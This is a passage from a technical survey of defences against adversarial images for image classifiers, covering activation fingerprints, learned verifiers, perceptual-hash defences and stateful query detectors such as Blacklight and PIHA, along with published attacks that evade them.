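Each test, or fingerprint, is the average activation of 50 neurons picked at random from the network's last layers. For every class, the builder measures this average on clean images of the class and on images that an attack has moved into it. The builder keeps the fingerprint only if the two groups differ enough. For a new image, the detector looks up the predicted class and adds up the evidence from K fingerprints:

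Σᵢ [ log P_clean(Fᵢ(x)) − log P_attack(Fᵢ(x)) ]

Fᵢ(x) is the value of the i-th fingerprint, and each P is a bell curve fitted to one of the two groups. The detector flags an image when the total is low.

With 20 fingerprints on ImageNet, this rule caught 96.5% to 98.7% of adversarial images at a false positive rate of 1%, across two networks and two attack methods. The designers ran no adaptive attack. Both methods were standard gradient attacks that targeted only the classifier and stopped once it was 70% confident in the wrong label. The designers also used the best 20 of 100,000 sampled fingerprints for each class, so the results do not measure how well random draws from a large bank would perform.

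Randomness stops an attacker from knowing in advance which test an image will face, but an attacker may still be able to make an image that passes them all. Carlini and Wagner beat random neuron switching by fooling many sampled networks on average, although the attack needed larger changes to the image. Feature matching looks like a more direct threat. Every fingerprint is an average of activations, so an image whose late-layer activations closely match those of a genuine toucan would pass any toucan fingerprint the system drew. The attack studies described above all predate Neural Fingerprints, so none of them tested it, and a 2026 paper on another detector cites the method but leaves it out of its comparison. The method's resistance to an informed attacker therefore remains to be shown.

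### Training a verifier on attacks aimed at it

That paper takes the opposite approach and exposes the detector to adaptive attacks while it is still learning. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, leave the classifier f unchanged and train a copy of it, the verifier v, to check its answers. For each training image with correct label y, they choose a wrong label r and search within 8/255 for an altered image x′ that minimises

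L(f, x′, r) − L(v, x′, y) + 0.05 · G(x′, r)

The first term pushes the classifier towards the wrong label, and the second pushes the verifier away from the right label. The third, G, is small when the classifier's activations resemble those of genuine images of class r. The verifier then learns to give x′ its original label. As the verifier improves, the search has to find images that are harder for it to label correctly.

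In use, the detector raises an alarm if the verifier gives the classifier's predicted label a probability below that label's threshold. The detector does not use activations at this stage. Each threshold is meant to flag 5% of clean images.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far attacked the complete system with 80-step searches for images that would fool both the classifier and the detector. The searches used in training had seven steps. For each test, they kept 1,000 images that had fooled the classifier and counted how many the detector accepted. On CIFAR-10, it accepted about 57%. Four simpler detectors, including one that read activations, accepted 98% to 100% when each faced an attack on its own score. In a separate comparison, removing the adaptive training raised the acceptance rate from 53.8% to 99.8%, so the training accounts for nearly all of the benefit.

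The activation term did not help detection. Without it, the detector accepted 51% of attacks on CIFAR-10 instead of 57%, although the verifier became less accurate on clean images. Without the term, the method is close to ordinary adversarial training, used here to train a verifier. The verifier also has the usual drawback of adversarial training, which is lower accuracy on clean images. It classified 85.7% of them correctly, compared with 93.4% for the classifier it checks.

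These tests are much more demanding than those most designers have run on their own detectors, but they leave gaps. The three L∞ attacks gave almost identical results, but this is limited reassurance because all three follow gradients of a joint objective, and Tramèr and colleagues warn that closely related attacks tend to succeed or fail together. Vashagh and Razavi-Far tried neither orthogonal steps nor feature matching. They also chose the target label in advance, whereas an attacker who would accept any of the nine wrong labels could try them all and keep the best result.

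The detector did far worse against an L2 attack, accepting 96% of the images on CIFAR-10 and 95% on SVHN, a collection of house numbers. Part of this gap may come from the size of the bound. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by the L∞ limit of 8/255 gives an L2 distance of about 1.74, while the L2 attack could go up to 3.0. The detector accepted only 38% on STL-10, where images are 96 by 96 pixels. At that size the L∞ limit allows an L2 distance of about 5.2, so the L2 limit of 3.0 is comparatively tight.

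*Learning to Verify* appeared in November 2026, and all of these results come from the verifier's designers. They have released the code, so other researchers can now attack the verifier.

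## Making a perceptual hash and comparing it with the previous image

Hash detectors compare images with one another and do not use the network's neurons, so the owner can replace the classifier without rebuilding the detector. An early hash detector, published in 2020, stores only one earlier image.

### From a picture to a code

A common perceptual hash relies on the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which describes a picture as a sum of waves of light and dark. Low-frequency waves capture broad areas of brightness, and high-frequency waves capture edges and texture. Zauner, whose 2010 thesis examines the hashes in a software library called pHash, gives the transform of a row of N grey values as

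X[n] = √(2/N) · Σₘ x[m] · cos( (2m + 1) · n · π / 2N )

where m runs from 0 to N − 1. X[n] is large when the brightness along the row rises and falls in step with the n-th wave. For a square picture, the software applies the transform in one direction and then in the other.

pHash computes its code in five steps:

1. Convert the picture to grey, keeping only its brightness.
2. Replace each pixel with the average of the 7 by 7 block around it, then shrink the picture to 32 by 32 pixels.
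3. Apply the DCT, which gives 1,024 values, one for each combination of horizontal and vertical frequency.
4. Keep an 8 by 8 block of low frequencies, leaving out the very lowest row and column.
5. Write 1 for each of these 64 values that is at or above their median, and 0 for each value below it.

The low frequencies make the code stable. Zauner explains that a few low-frequency values hold most of a picture's information and that ordinary image processing usually changes them little. JPEG compression uses the same property.

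Some versions, including those in the imageproc software library and the 2020 defence, compare each value with the mean of the block instead of the median. About half the bits are always 1 with the median, but not necessarily with the mean, because a few very large values can pull the mean above most of the others.

### A small example

Suppose a picture is a single row of eight grey values, and the code uses only X[1] to X[4]. Here are three such rows:

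- Original: 200, 190, 90, 80, 60, 50, 120, 130
- Altered: 208, 182, 82, 88, 68, 42, 128, 122
- Unrelated: 40, 60, 150, 160, 70, 60, 180, 190

Every value in the altered row differs from the original by 8 steps, the most that the usual perturbation bound allows. The transform gives these results:

| Row | X[1] | X[2] | X[3] | X[4] | Mean | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.5 | 120.3 | −2.9 | 7.1 | 50.2 | 1100 |
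| Altered | 77.7 | 116.0 | 5.3 | 18.4 | 54.3 | 1100 |
| Unrelated | −89.7 | 5.7 | −119.8 | 3.5 | −50.0 | 0101 |

The Hamming distance is the number of positions at which two codes differ. It is 0 between the original and the altered row, and 2 between the original and the unrelated row, whose codes differ in the first and last positions. A bit flips only when its value crosses the mean. The alteration raised X[4] from 7.1 to 18.4, which is still far below the mean, so its bit stayed at 0.

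The example also shows why pHash leaves out the lowest frequencies. X[0] measures overall brightness, and it is 460 for the original row and 455 for the unrelated one. Including it would raise the means to about 132 and 51, each higher than every other value in its own row. Both rows would then have the same code, 10000.

Full codes work the same way. Wang, Jan and colleagues (2021), in *It’s Not What It Looks Like*, show two pictures that share the 64-bit code e2a43f415352c3f5 and a third with the code fc231cf82376b90c. Each character stands for four bits. The first characters, e and f, are 1110 and 1111, which differ in one bit. Over all sixteen characters, the two codes differ in 32 of the 64 bits, the distance Zauner expects for unrelated images.

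pHash's *Design & Validation* page suggests a threshold of 22 differing bits for deciding that two pictures come from the same source. If the bits of unrelated pictures were like independent coin tosses, about 1% of unrelated pairs would fall within that threshold by chance. The page also warns that the hash does not measure similarity of meaning. Two photographs of different dogs may have very different codes, while a dog and a cat in the same pose against the same background may have similar ones.

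### Why one hash is not enough

A perceptual hash is useful because small changes to an image barely alter it, but this also means that a hash cannot reveal an attack on its own. A cat picture with a small adversarial change still has an ordinary hash for a cat picture. The detector can use the hash only to tell that the picture closely resembles another one whose hash it has.

*Double Down on Defense* (2026) describes the typical system for detecting copies, in which a platform compares the hash of each new image with registered reference hashes, for example to find re-uploads of known harmful content. A classifier's owner has no such list of originals, because an attacker can start from any photograph, but the owner can keep the images that the attacker sends during the attack.

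Zauner describes systems that check an image's integrity by storing a signed hash of the original or hiding one inside the image as a watermark. Even if that hash can be trusted, an adversarial version of the image would pass the check if the hash tolerates small changes.

A match does not prove an attack either, because a customer who uploads the same photograph twice, or saves it again at a lower quality, also produces two nearly identical codes. The hash is stable mainly under changes that aren't designed to alter it. *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks* (2021) reports that earlier studies found hashes robust to small amounts of resizing, cropping and blurring. An attacker who targets the hash can change it much more.

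### Reusing the previous label

Most attacks repeatedly adjust an image based on the classifier's outputs. In *Defend Against Adversarial Samples by Using Perceptual Hash*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2020) aimed to prevent this by giving every altered version the same label as the original, so that the attacker learns nothing from the outputs.

Their defence places what they call a judgment layer in front of the classifier. It stores the previous image and its label, then compares each new image with the stored one in two ways. N_hash is the Hamming distance between the two hashes, and N_pixel is the number of pixels that differ. With a threshold T, the rule is:

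reuse the previous label if N_hash ≤ T or N_pixel ≤ T

classify the new image if N_hash > T and N_pixel > T

An image therefore reaches the network only if it differs from the previous image on both measures. The defence returns a label either way without raising an alarm, and the user can't tell whether the network produced that label for this image or the previous one.

The two comparisons suit different attacks. PGD changes nearly every pixel, so N_pixel is large, but the changes are small and the hash should barely change. A drastic change to a single pixel affects every frequency in the picture and may flip many hash bits whose coefficients were close to the mean, but N_pixel is only 1.

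Liu and colleagues tested the defence on CIFAR-10, whose pictures are only 32 by 32 pixels, so they shrank them to 16 by 16 before hashing. They set the threshold T to 10% of the pixels in the shrunken picture, or 25.6 pixels. They write that a threshold of 1% would have been enough for one-pixel changes but too low to work well against other attacks.

Liu and colleagues' hash takes the mean over the lowest 16 by 16 frequencies. A 16 by 16 picture has no other frequencies, so only the shrinking removes fine detail. They also don't mention leaving out the overall brightness value. If they included it, their codes would contain fewer 1s, and unrelated pictures would have more similar codes than they should.

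After each comparison, the new image replaces the stored one. If the two were similar, the stored label stays and now applies to the new image. The printed algorithm mistakenly counts the pixel differences between "Image 1" and itself, which would always give zero, so every image would receive the first image's label. The surrounding text makes clear that the comparison should be with Image 2.

Returning a stored label is much faster than running the network, and an attacker could notice the difference. Liu and colleagues therefore added a time layer, which delays the stored label until the network would normally have returned one. On average, the defence added 0.016 seconds per image, compared with the 1.43 seconds DenseNet took to classify one.

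### Results on CIFAR-10

Liu and colleagues ran two attacks with and without the defence. The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) uses the network's gradients to find pixels that, when changed, raise the wrong class's score and lower the other classes' scores. It changes those pixels and repeats the process. The One Pixel Attack needs only the classifier's outputs. It starts with a set of candidate changes, combines them into new ones and keeps any that work better. They ran it with one, three and five pixels.

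| Attack | Network | Success without the defence | Success with the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA | Small network with two convolutional layers | 59% | 37% |
| JSMA | LeNet | 74% | 50% |
| JSMA | ResNet | 38% | 23% |
| One to five pixels, a chosen wrong label | Average of six networks | 24% | 7% |
| One to five pixels, any wrong label | Average of six networks | 59% | 14% |

According to the paper's abstract, the defence cut JSMA's success rate by an average of 36.3%. This is a relative reduction. In absolute terms, the rate fell by an average of about 20 percentage points.

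The reason some few-pixel attacks still succeeded is unclear. If each version of a picture has five altered pixels, any two versions differ in at most ten pixels, well below the threshold. Every version should therefore receive the same label as the first image in the attack, which should succeed only if that label was wrong. The network may have misclassified the clean picture, or, if the attack started with an altered picture, the first random change may have happened to work.

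The results are consistent with both explanations, although Liu and colleagues tested neither. When any wrong label counted as a success, the remaining success rate was 32% on LeNet, the least accurate of the six networks, and 9% to 12% on the others. On every network, the remaining rate also rose with the number of altered pixels, as one would expect if some of the first random changes worked.

The results for JSMA are similar. As Liu and colleagues increased the attack's strength, its success rate rose from 55% to 62% on the small undefended network but stayed at about 37% with the defence. Some of that 37% may be the network's ordinary errors, but we can't tell how much because the paper does not report how often each network misclassified the same pictures before any attack. So the defence may have blocked these attacks more completely than the table suggests.

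Liu and colleagues also give no results for a stream of clean images. Such a test would show how often the defence gives a clean image the label of an unrelated image before it. These errors are the defence's false positives, and when the two images belong to different classes, the clean image gets a wrong label and nobody notices.

### Clearing the memory

The remaining weaknesses follow from the algorithm itself, and Liu and colleagues did not test them. The simplest is that the detector stores only the previous image. An attacker can therefore send an unrelated photograph between every two versions of the target image. The detector compares each new version with the unrelated photograph and finds that both the hash and the pixels differ, so it passes the version to the network and the attacker gets a genuine answer.

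This would only double the number of queries. A HopSkipJumpAttack of 1,000 queries would need 2,000, which would take just over a minute at the rate Google's service allowed in 2019.

On a busy service, the attacker might not need the extra photographs. If all customers share one memory, other people's images will often arrive between the attacker's queries and clear it. A separate memory for each customer would prevent that, but the attacker could still clear it deliberately by sending extra photographs. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) had already proposed comparing each query with many of the same user's earlier ones. Liu and colleagues suggested, as future work, storing the hashes of specific images.

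A longer record doesn't help against an attacker who has a copy of the network. Chen, Carlini and Wagner point out that defenders can't see a white-box attacker's offline computation. The attacker can run JSMA in private and send only the finished image. Unless the service has just received a similar picture, that image goes straight to the network, and the success rate on the small network should return to about 59%. The reported fall to 37% applies only if the attacker queries the network through the judgment layer while the attack is running.

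### Passing on a wrong label

The defence assumes that the earlier of two similar images has the right label. This assumption can be false if an adversarial image arrives first. Suppose an attacker alters a photograph of a stop sign in private and sends it to the network, which labels it as a speed limit. The memory stores that label. If the clean photograph comes next, the defence matches it to the altered one and labels it as a speed limit too, although the network would have classified it correctly.

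Some clean images are also nearly identical but need different labels. For example, a fixed camera may photograph two road signs that differ only in a digit, one after the other and in the same position. Zauner gives road signs and number plates as examples of pictures whose meaning depends on small details. A hash built from low frequencies discards much of that detail, and the rule needs only one of its two measures to be small, so the second sign may receive the first sign's label.

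The defence would do worse on video. Each new image replaces the stored one but keeps the old label, so a label can pass along a chain of small changes. If a lorry slowly replaces a car in front of a camera, every frame may be similar to the one before it, so the defence keeps returning "car" after the car has gone. Comparing each new image with the first in the chain would limit this drift, but an attacker could then change the image gradually until the defence treated it as unrelated to the first.

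### Feeding the hash into the network

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Defending against adversarial examples using perceptual image hashing*, combine the hash of the input image with the network's parameters, so that the hash influences the classification. An adversarial change barely affects the hash, so part of what determines the label stays almost constant. This makes the classifier more robust without flagging inputs or needing an earlier image.

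Wu and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 against several common white-box and black-box attacks. They report that it significantly improved accuracy on adversarial examples, but describe the resulting model as robust only "to some extent".

An adaptive attacker may be able to exploit the hash's stability. A standard white-box attack that tries to follow gradients through the hash may fail simply because the step that turns each frequency value into a 0 or a 1 has no useful gradient. But if small changes to the image don't change the hash, the attacker can treat it as a constant. The combined parameters for that image are then constant too, leaving an ordinary network whose gradients the attacker can follow from the pixels to the label.

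## Keeping a record of past queries to spot an attack in progress

Liu and colleagues' defence stores one image, so an attacker can clear its memory by sending a single unrelated photograph. A service can avoid this weakness by keeping a fingerprint of every query. Query-based attacks send many near-copies of one picture, which the service can then recognise even when thousands of other pictures arrive between them, and it can stop answering before the attack succeeds.

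### The four parts

Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, divide these detectors into four parts. A feature extractor turns each incoming image into a fingerprint. A query store holds the fingerprints of earlier images. A similarity rule compares the new fingerprint with the stored ones and counts it as a collision if they are too close. Each collision triggers an action, usually refusing to answer or banning the account. Otherwise, the classifier labels the image as usual.

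Chen, Carlini and Wagner built the first such detector for adversarial images in 2019 and called the approach stateful detection. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) is faster and works across accounts. *PIHA* (Choi, Shin and Choi, 2023) uses perceptual hashing.

| Part | Stateful detection | Blacklight | PIHA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint | 256 numbers from a trained network | 50 cryptographic hashes of rounded pixel values | Code built from local texture patterns |
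| Store | One per account | One for all users | One for all users |
| Similarity rule | Average distance to the 50 nearest stored queries | Share of hashes in common with the closest stored query | Hamming distance to the closest stored query |
| Action | Ban the account | Refuse the query | Refuse the query |

Only PIHA uses a perceptual hash in the strict sense. Stateful detection's 256 numbers also reflect how an image looks, but they are continuous values rather than a short code. Blacklight's hashes are cryptographic, so each one changes completely if any of its input values changes.

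### Stateful detection

Chen, Carlini and Wagner needed a measure of distance that an attacker could not inflate with a trivial edit. Plain pixel distance fails this test. Adding 0.05 to every value of a CIFAR-10 picture, on a scale from 0 to 1, barely brightens it but moves it by 2.77 in L2 distance. They therefore trained a small network, the encoder, with the loss

L = ‖eᵢ − eₚ‖² + max(0, m² − ‖eⱼ − eₙ‖²)

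Here eᵢ and eₚ are the encodings of a picture and an altered copy, such as one that is rotated, shifted or brighter, and eⱼ and eₙ are the encodings of two different pictures. The first term pulls the encodings of copies together, and the second pushes those of different pictures apart until their squared distance reaches m², which was set to 10. Two different pictures at a squared distance of 4 add a penalty of 6, and at 10 or more they add nothing.

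For each new query, the detector finds the 50 closest earlier queries from the same account and averages their distances. It raises an alarm if the average falls below a threshold, which is set so that a random stream of CIFAR-10 training pictures would cause a false alarm 0.1% of the time. Averaging over more neighbours allowed a higher threshold at the same false positive rate, but the gain levelled off at about 50 neighbours. But an account can always send 50 queries before the detector can react. After an alarm, the service clears the account's record and bans the user, either at once or after a random delay that hides which query caused the ban.

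Chen, Carlini and Wagner tested two attacks that use only the model's predicted label, with an L∞ bound of 0.05 on the perturbation. Boundary Attack needed 14,720 queries on average and set off 288 alarms. NES, which estimates gradients from random samples around the image, needed 325,200 queries and set off 6,377. Both attacks succeeded every time because the test let the attacker continue after each alarm as if from a new account. The number of alarms therefore indicates how many accounts an attacker needs to make one adversarial image. Creating 288 accounts is a real obstacle if each requires a credit card or phone number, but not if an email address is enough.

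*Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (2022) explains that a detector that needs k stored queries can raise at most one alarm in every k + 1 queries. With k = 50, the two query counts allow at most 289 and 6,376 alarms, and stateful detection raised nearly all of them. Its weakness is that it answers 50 queries before each alarm.

### Blacklight

Blacklight makes a fingerprint in four steps. The settings here are those for CIFAR-10, whose pictures have 3,072 values:

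1. Add a secret random picture, called a salt, to the image and round the result coarsely.
2. Lay the values out in one row and slide a window of 20 values along it, one value at a time. This gives 3,053 overlapping segments.
3. Compute a cryptographic hash of each segment, using a second secret value.
4. Keep the top 50 hashes in numerical order.

The rounding formula, from the final version of the paper by Li and colleagues, is

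Q(x) = ⌊ ((x + salt) mod 255) / 50 ⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. Rounding removes most small changes, and the salt hides which values lie close to a rounding boundary. Hash values are effectively random, so the top 50 are a random sample of the segments. Near-copies share most of their segments, however, and so they also share most of their top 50. A new query collides if it has more than 25 of its 50 hashes in common with any one stored query, a share above 0.5.

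Suppose an attacker sends a CIFAR-10 picture and then a copy in which every value is one step higher. A value of 112 with a salt of 30 gives 142, which rounds to 2, and the raised value gives 143, which also rounds to 2. A value of 119 with the same salt goes from 149 to 150, so its rounded value changes from 2 to 3. Of the 255 possible sums, 6 cross a boundary in this way. A segment keeps its hash only if all 20 of its rounded values stay the same, and the chance of that is

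(1 − 6/255)²⁰ ≈ 0.62

About 1,900 of the 3,053 segments therefore keep their hashes, as do about 31 of the 50 in the fingerprint. One or two of these may drop out of the copy's top 50 because new hashes outrank them. That leaves an overlap of about 30 hashes out of 50, or 0.6, so Blacklight refuses the copy.

If every value rises by two steps instead, the chance falls to 0.38 and the overlap to about 19 hashes, so Blacklight answers. Li and colleagues derive an upper limit on the probability of a collision when D of the N segment hashes differ:

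Q⁺(D) = Σₖ₌₂₆⁵⁰ C(N − D, k) · C(D, 50 − k) / C(N, 50)

In the experiments, the actual collision rate stayed close to this limit, which is about 95% for the one-step copy and 3% for the two-step copy.

This narrow range suits the detector's purpose. By default, NES samples points within 0.001 of the current image, about a quarter of a step, so its queries collide easily. But if an attacker sends a clean photograph and then a finished adversarial version that uses the full 8 steps at every value, the two share only about one hash in 50. The DCT hash in the previous section gave the same code to two rows of pixels that differed by the same 8 steps.

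Li and colleagues tested Blacklight on eight attacks and four image collections, with up to 100,000 queries per attack. It detected every attack. It usually did so within 2 to 8 queries, but Boundary Attack took 18 to 42 because it starts far from the target picture and closes in slowly. When Blacklight refused every query it flagged, no attack succeeded. They also ran stateful detection on CIFAR-10 against an attacker who switched accounts after each ban:

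| CIFAR-10, eight attacks | Stateful detection | Blacklight |
|---|---|---|
| Average queries before the first detection | 52–54 | 2–25 |
| Share of attack queries flagged | 1.0–2.1% | 64–99% |
| Attacks that still succeeded | 85–100% | 0% |
| Search time with a million stored queries | 12 seconds | 4–8 milliseconds |

The second row understates how well stateful detection recognises attacks, because it can raise at most one alarm every 51 queries, which caps its share at about 2%. The third row is the fairer comparison if new accounts are cheap.

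Blacklight is fast because it indexes the store by hash value. For each new query, it looks up the query's 50 hashes and finds the stored query that appears most often in the results, so the search takes about as long with a million stored queries as with a thousand. A fingerprint is 1.6 kilobytes, and a million queries need about 2 gigabytes. Li and colleagues cite 300 million images a day for Facebook, which would need about 600 gigabytes for each day of history.

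### PIHA

PIHA is meant to recognise copies that differ by more than Blacklight allows. According to Feng and colleagues, it first applies a low-pass filter, which removes fine detail, including most of a small perturbation. It then converts the picture to HSV or YCbCr, colour systems that separate brightness from colour. Finally, it divides the picture into blocks and computes local binary patterns, which record texture.

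A local binary pattern compares a pixel with its eight neighbours and records 1 for each neighbour that is at least as bright and 0 for each that is darker. If the pixel's value is 100 and its neighbours' values are 90, 105, 120, 98, 100, 130, 80 and 95, the pattern is 01101100. Adding 20 to all nine values leaves every comparison unchanged, so the brighter picture has the same pattern.

SeokHwan Choi, one of PIHA's designers, writes in *Robust Defense Techniques against Adversarial Examples for Image-based Deep Learning Models* (2022) that an attacker can easily weaken the earlier defences. Changing an image's brightness is one obvious way to weaken Blacklight. By the calculation above, raising every value by 10 steps leaves fewer than 1% of the segments intact.

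Stateful detection works better against brightness changes because its designers trained the encoder to be insensitive to them. When Chen, Carlini and Wagner varied the brightness of NES queries at random, the detector still raised 264 alarms in about 13,500 queries, again nearly the maximum.

SeokHwan Choi also reports that PIHA flagged more attack queries than either earlier design. Feng and colleagues, who had no stake in either system, found that standard attacks almost never succeeded against the best of these defences. Their own attacks, which adjust queries to avoid collisions, almost always succeeded.

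### One store per account or one for everyone

A separate store for each account is simple to search and limits how much one customer's queries can affect another's. But an attacker can split the queries across several accounts. In one attack on stateful detection recorded by Li and colleagues, the attacker sent 328 queries and changed accounts after every ban. The service answered 322 of them, enough for the attack to succeed. An attacker who knew the limit could also send 30 queries from each account without ever triggering an alarm.

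With a shared store, the detector compares each query with those from every account, so switching accounts does not help an attacker. Bans also become unnecessary, so an honest user who triggers a false alarm loses one answer rather than the whole account. However, the search is much larger. Li and colleagues found that with a million queries in one store, stateful detection took 240 times as long as the classifier, which makes its original search method too slow for a busy service.

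A shared record can also produce a match when two unrelated customers upload the same popular picture. The chance of this grows with the number of customers and the length of the record.

### Similar pictures from honest users

All of these detectors assume that honest users rarely send near-copies. Li and colleagues tested this by sending Blacklight a million ImageNet pictures, and it flagged 0.37% of them. They then downloaded 80,000 Flickr photographs for each of 20 search words, so that each batch showed similar things. Blacklight again flagged 0.37% on average, ranging from 0.03% for "fly" to 1.01% for "snail". At that rate, a service that receives 300 million images a day would refuse about 1.1 million honest queries daily.

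Blacklight raises more false alarms on video frames. Li and colleagues extracted 587,137 frames from videos of celebrities and removed 33,227 that were identical to others. Blacklight flagged 1.74% of the frames they then sent. Identical pictures always have identical fingerprints, so the rate would have been about 7% with the duplicates included. A service could avoid false alarms from exact copies by repeating its earlier answer, which tells an attacker nothing new.

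Li and colleagues chose cryptographic hashes largely because of such pictures. When they tried dhash, a perceptual hash, it flagged more than 10% of the Flickr photographs and 67% of the video frames. Perceptual hashes are meant to match different versions of a picture, so they also match consecutive frames. PIHA uses a different hash, so these figures don't apply to it directly, but any hash that ignores brightness and fine detail will also match more benign pictures. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) treats this trade-off between detecting attacks and raising false alarms as fundamental, and derives upper limits on detection rates for a general class of fingerprints.

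A fixed security camera may be the worst case. Frames of an empty car park differ mainly by sensor noise, and images that differ by one step per value are similar enough to collide in Blacklight. A separate store for each account would not help, because the same customer sends all the frames.

Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, address this case with a second check. Once their detector has found a group of similar queries, it examines how the classifier's probabilities change from one query to the next. An attacker chooses each query based on earlier answers, so the probabilities are linked over time, whereas Lee and colleagues expect the probabilities for clean camera frames to be independent. In the main test, their detector caught every attack sequence with a false positive rate of at most 6%, compared with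 42% for another recent detector. The independence assumption is doubtful for slow scenes, because if a lorry gradually enters the picture, the probabilities will also change gradually.

Some newer designs have no published false positive rate. Ali, Azad and colleagues criticise AdvQDet for this in *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*. AdvQDet answers a near-copy with the label of the stored image it most resembles, so a false alarm can give an honest user the wrong label without warning, as with Liu and colleagues' defence.

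### Attacks that leave no series

A record of queries does not help against a transfer attack, which sends only one finished image. Chen, Carlini and Wagner found that such images fooled an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier 74% of the time when made with the fast gradient sign method and 59% of the time when made with a C&W attack. They recommend combining the detector with ensemble adversarial training, which trains the classifier on adversarial examples made with several other networks. This training cut the two rates to 14% and 16%, about the same as the new classifier's error rate on clean images, but it also raised that error rate from 7.8% to 14.6%.

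An attacker who will accept any misclassified picture, rather than an altered version of a particular one, doesn't need an attack algorithm. If a classifier is 92% accurate, sending it about 13 ordinary photographs should produce an error, and the photographs don't need to resemble each other.

Very short attacks also give the detector fewer queries to compare. To imitate future attacks that need fewer queries, Li and colleagues kept an evenly spaced sample of the queries from recorded attacks. With 50 queries left, Blacklight detected every attack of four types and 89% of Boundary Attacks. With 10 left, it detected 91% to 100% of attacks of three types, but only 48% of Boundary Attacks and 31% of attacks with the label-only version of NES.

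### How long the record lasts

No service can keep every fingerprint forever, so Li and colleagues suggest emptying the store about once a day. An attacker could stop at each refusal and resume after the next reset. In their CIFAR-10 test, the fastest attack needed 1,092 resets, which would take about three years at one a day. If heavy traffic forced the service to empty the store every hour, the same attack would take about 46 days.

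An attacker can more easily clear a store that keeps a fixed number of queries, because unrelated pictures push out the old ones. Chen, Carlini and Wagner estimated the cost of attacking a detector that stores 10,000 queries per account, assuming the attacker knew exactly when the next alarm was due. At Google's price of $1.50 per thousand queries, their most effective attack would cost about $1,500 per adversarial image, compared with about $20 against a service without the detector.

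## How attackers adjust their queries to avoid a match

Instead of waiting for the store to empty, an attacker can try to make each query different enough from earlier ones to avoid a collision. But these changes can also make the answers useless.

### Disguising each query

Chen, Carlini and Wagner proposed the first method of this kind, query blinding, and tried it on their own detector. The attacker wants to learn how the classifier labels a picture x without sending x itself. A blinding function turns x into a different picture x′, for example by rotating or brightening it, and a revealing function estimates the answer for x from the answer for x′. For ordinary image changes, the attacker uses the answer for x′ as the answer for x, because a change such as a slight rotation doesn't alter what the picture shows.

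This assumption is weakest near a decision boundary, where attacks most depend on it. A tiny difference there decides the label, so a rotation may flip it for reasons unrelated to the small change that the attacker is testing. When Chen, Carlini and Wagner added blinding to the NES attack, it succeeded in 55% of attempts with random brightness changes, 7% with rotations, 4% with shifts and none with Gaussian noise. Every version that succeeded set off more than 100 alarms per adversarial image. Roughly doubling the distortion from the brightness changes lowered the success rate to 43%. It also made the gradient estimates less precise, so the attack needed more queries and set off 481 alarms instead of 264.

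Disguising the queries with a neural network worked better. The network was trained to produce images that are far from the original but keep its label. With it, the attack succeeded 76% of the time and set off 97 alarms in about 13,400 queries, little more than a third of the maximum possible number of alarms.

Feng and colleagues tried simple blinding against Blacklight and PIHA, rotating, shifting and zooming each query at random by up to 10 degrees or 10%. On CIFAR-10, five of six attacks succeeded at most 2% of the time. The transformed queries often escaped detection, but the model's answers to them were too imprecise to guide the attacks. Square Attack, which changes randomly chosen squares by the full amount allowed, did better. It succeeded on about a third of the images, typically in two queries, when the detector had stored almost no earlier queries to compare.

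### Learning from refusals

An attacker who transforms queries at random is guessing how different they have to be to avoid a match. Feng and colleagues realised that the attacker can learn this from the detector's responses. Blacklight and PIHA reject only queries that match an earlier one, so each response shows whether the query was too similar. Feng and colleagues' method, Oracle-guided Adaptive Rejection Sampling (OARS), uses these responses in two stages.

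The attacker first uses a binary search to find the smallest distance between queries that avoids most matches. At each step, the attacker sends a few noisy copies of a picture at a trial distance, then increases the distance if the service refuses too many and reduces it otherwise. The attacker then runs the attack at the resulting distance, replacing any refused query with a new random one.

The same principle applies to the other parts of an attack. Each step that moves the picture must be long enough to avoid a match. The last queries in HopSkipJumpAttack's binary search are almost identical, so the OARS version stops the search earlier and accepts a less exact position.

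The attacker doesn't need to know which detector the service uses, or whether it uses one at all. The method requires only that matches become rarer as queries get farther apart, which holds for any detector based on similarity. *The Adaptive Arms Race* (2023) argues more generally that such a defence is vulnerable to any way of generating queries that avoids a match and still lets the attack work.

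### What wider spacing costs

The attacker pays for the wider spacing with a less accurate gradient. NES estimates the gradient as

∇L ≈ (1/σn) · Σᵢ L(x + σuᵢ) · uᵢ

where each uᵢ is a random direction, n is the number of queries and σ is the spacing. With a small σ, the answers reflect the slope of the loss at x itself. With a large σ, they reflect its average slope over a longer distance, which may be quite different.

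Suppose changing one pixel by h changes the loss by h − 4h². The true slope at the starting point is 1. An attacker who estimates it from a single query at distance h gets (h − 4h²)/h = 1 − 4h. At a distance of 0.01, the estimate is 0.96, which is nearly right. At 0.1 it is 0.6, which still has the correct sign. At 0.3 it is −0.2, so the attacker would move the pixel the wrong way.

OARS therefore works if queries can be far enough apart to avoid a match but close enough to give roughly the right direction. The defender can try to rule out such distances by matching more distant pictures, but then more queries from honest users match too.

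Hooda and colleagues put this conflict into a formula for a simple detector. Its fingerprint rounds each of an image's d values to the nearest whole number, and it flags a query only if all the rounded values equal those of an earlier query. The attacker adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation β to every value. In the best case for the detector, each original value is exactly a whole number, so a copy keeps its fingerprint only if no value moves by more than 0.5. The detection rate α_det and false positive rate α_fp then satisfy

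α_det ≤ 1 − (1 − α_fp) · [1 − (2Φ(0.5/β) − 1)^d]

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The published theorem has (2 − 2Φ(0.5/β))^d in place of the square bracket. That is the probability that every value crosses a rounding boundary, but a single crossing is enough to change the fingerprint.

With 20 values and a false positive rate of 0.2%, the corrected limit on the detection rate falls from 98% at a noise level of β = 0.15 to 40% at β = 0.25 and 0.2% at β = 0.5.

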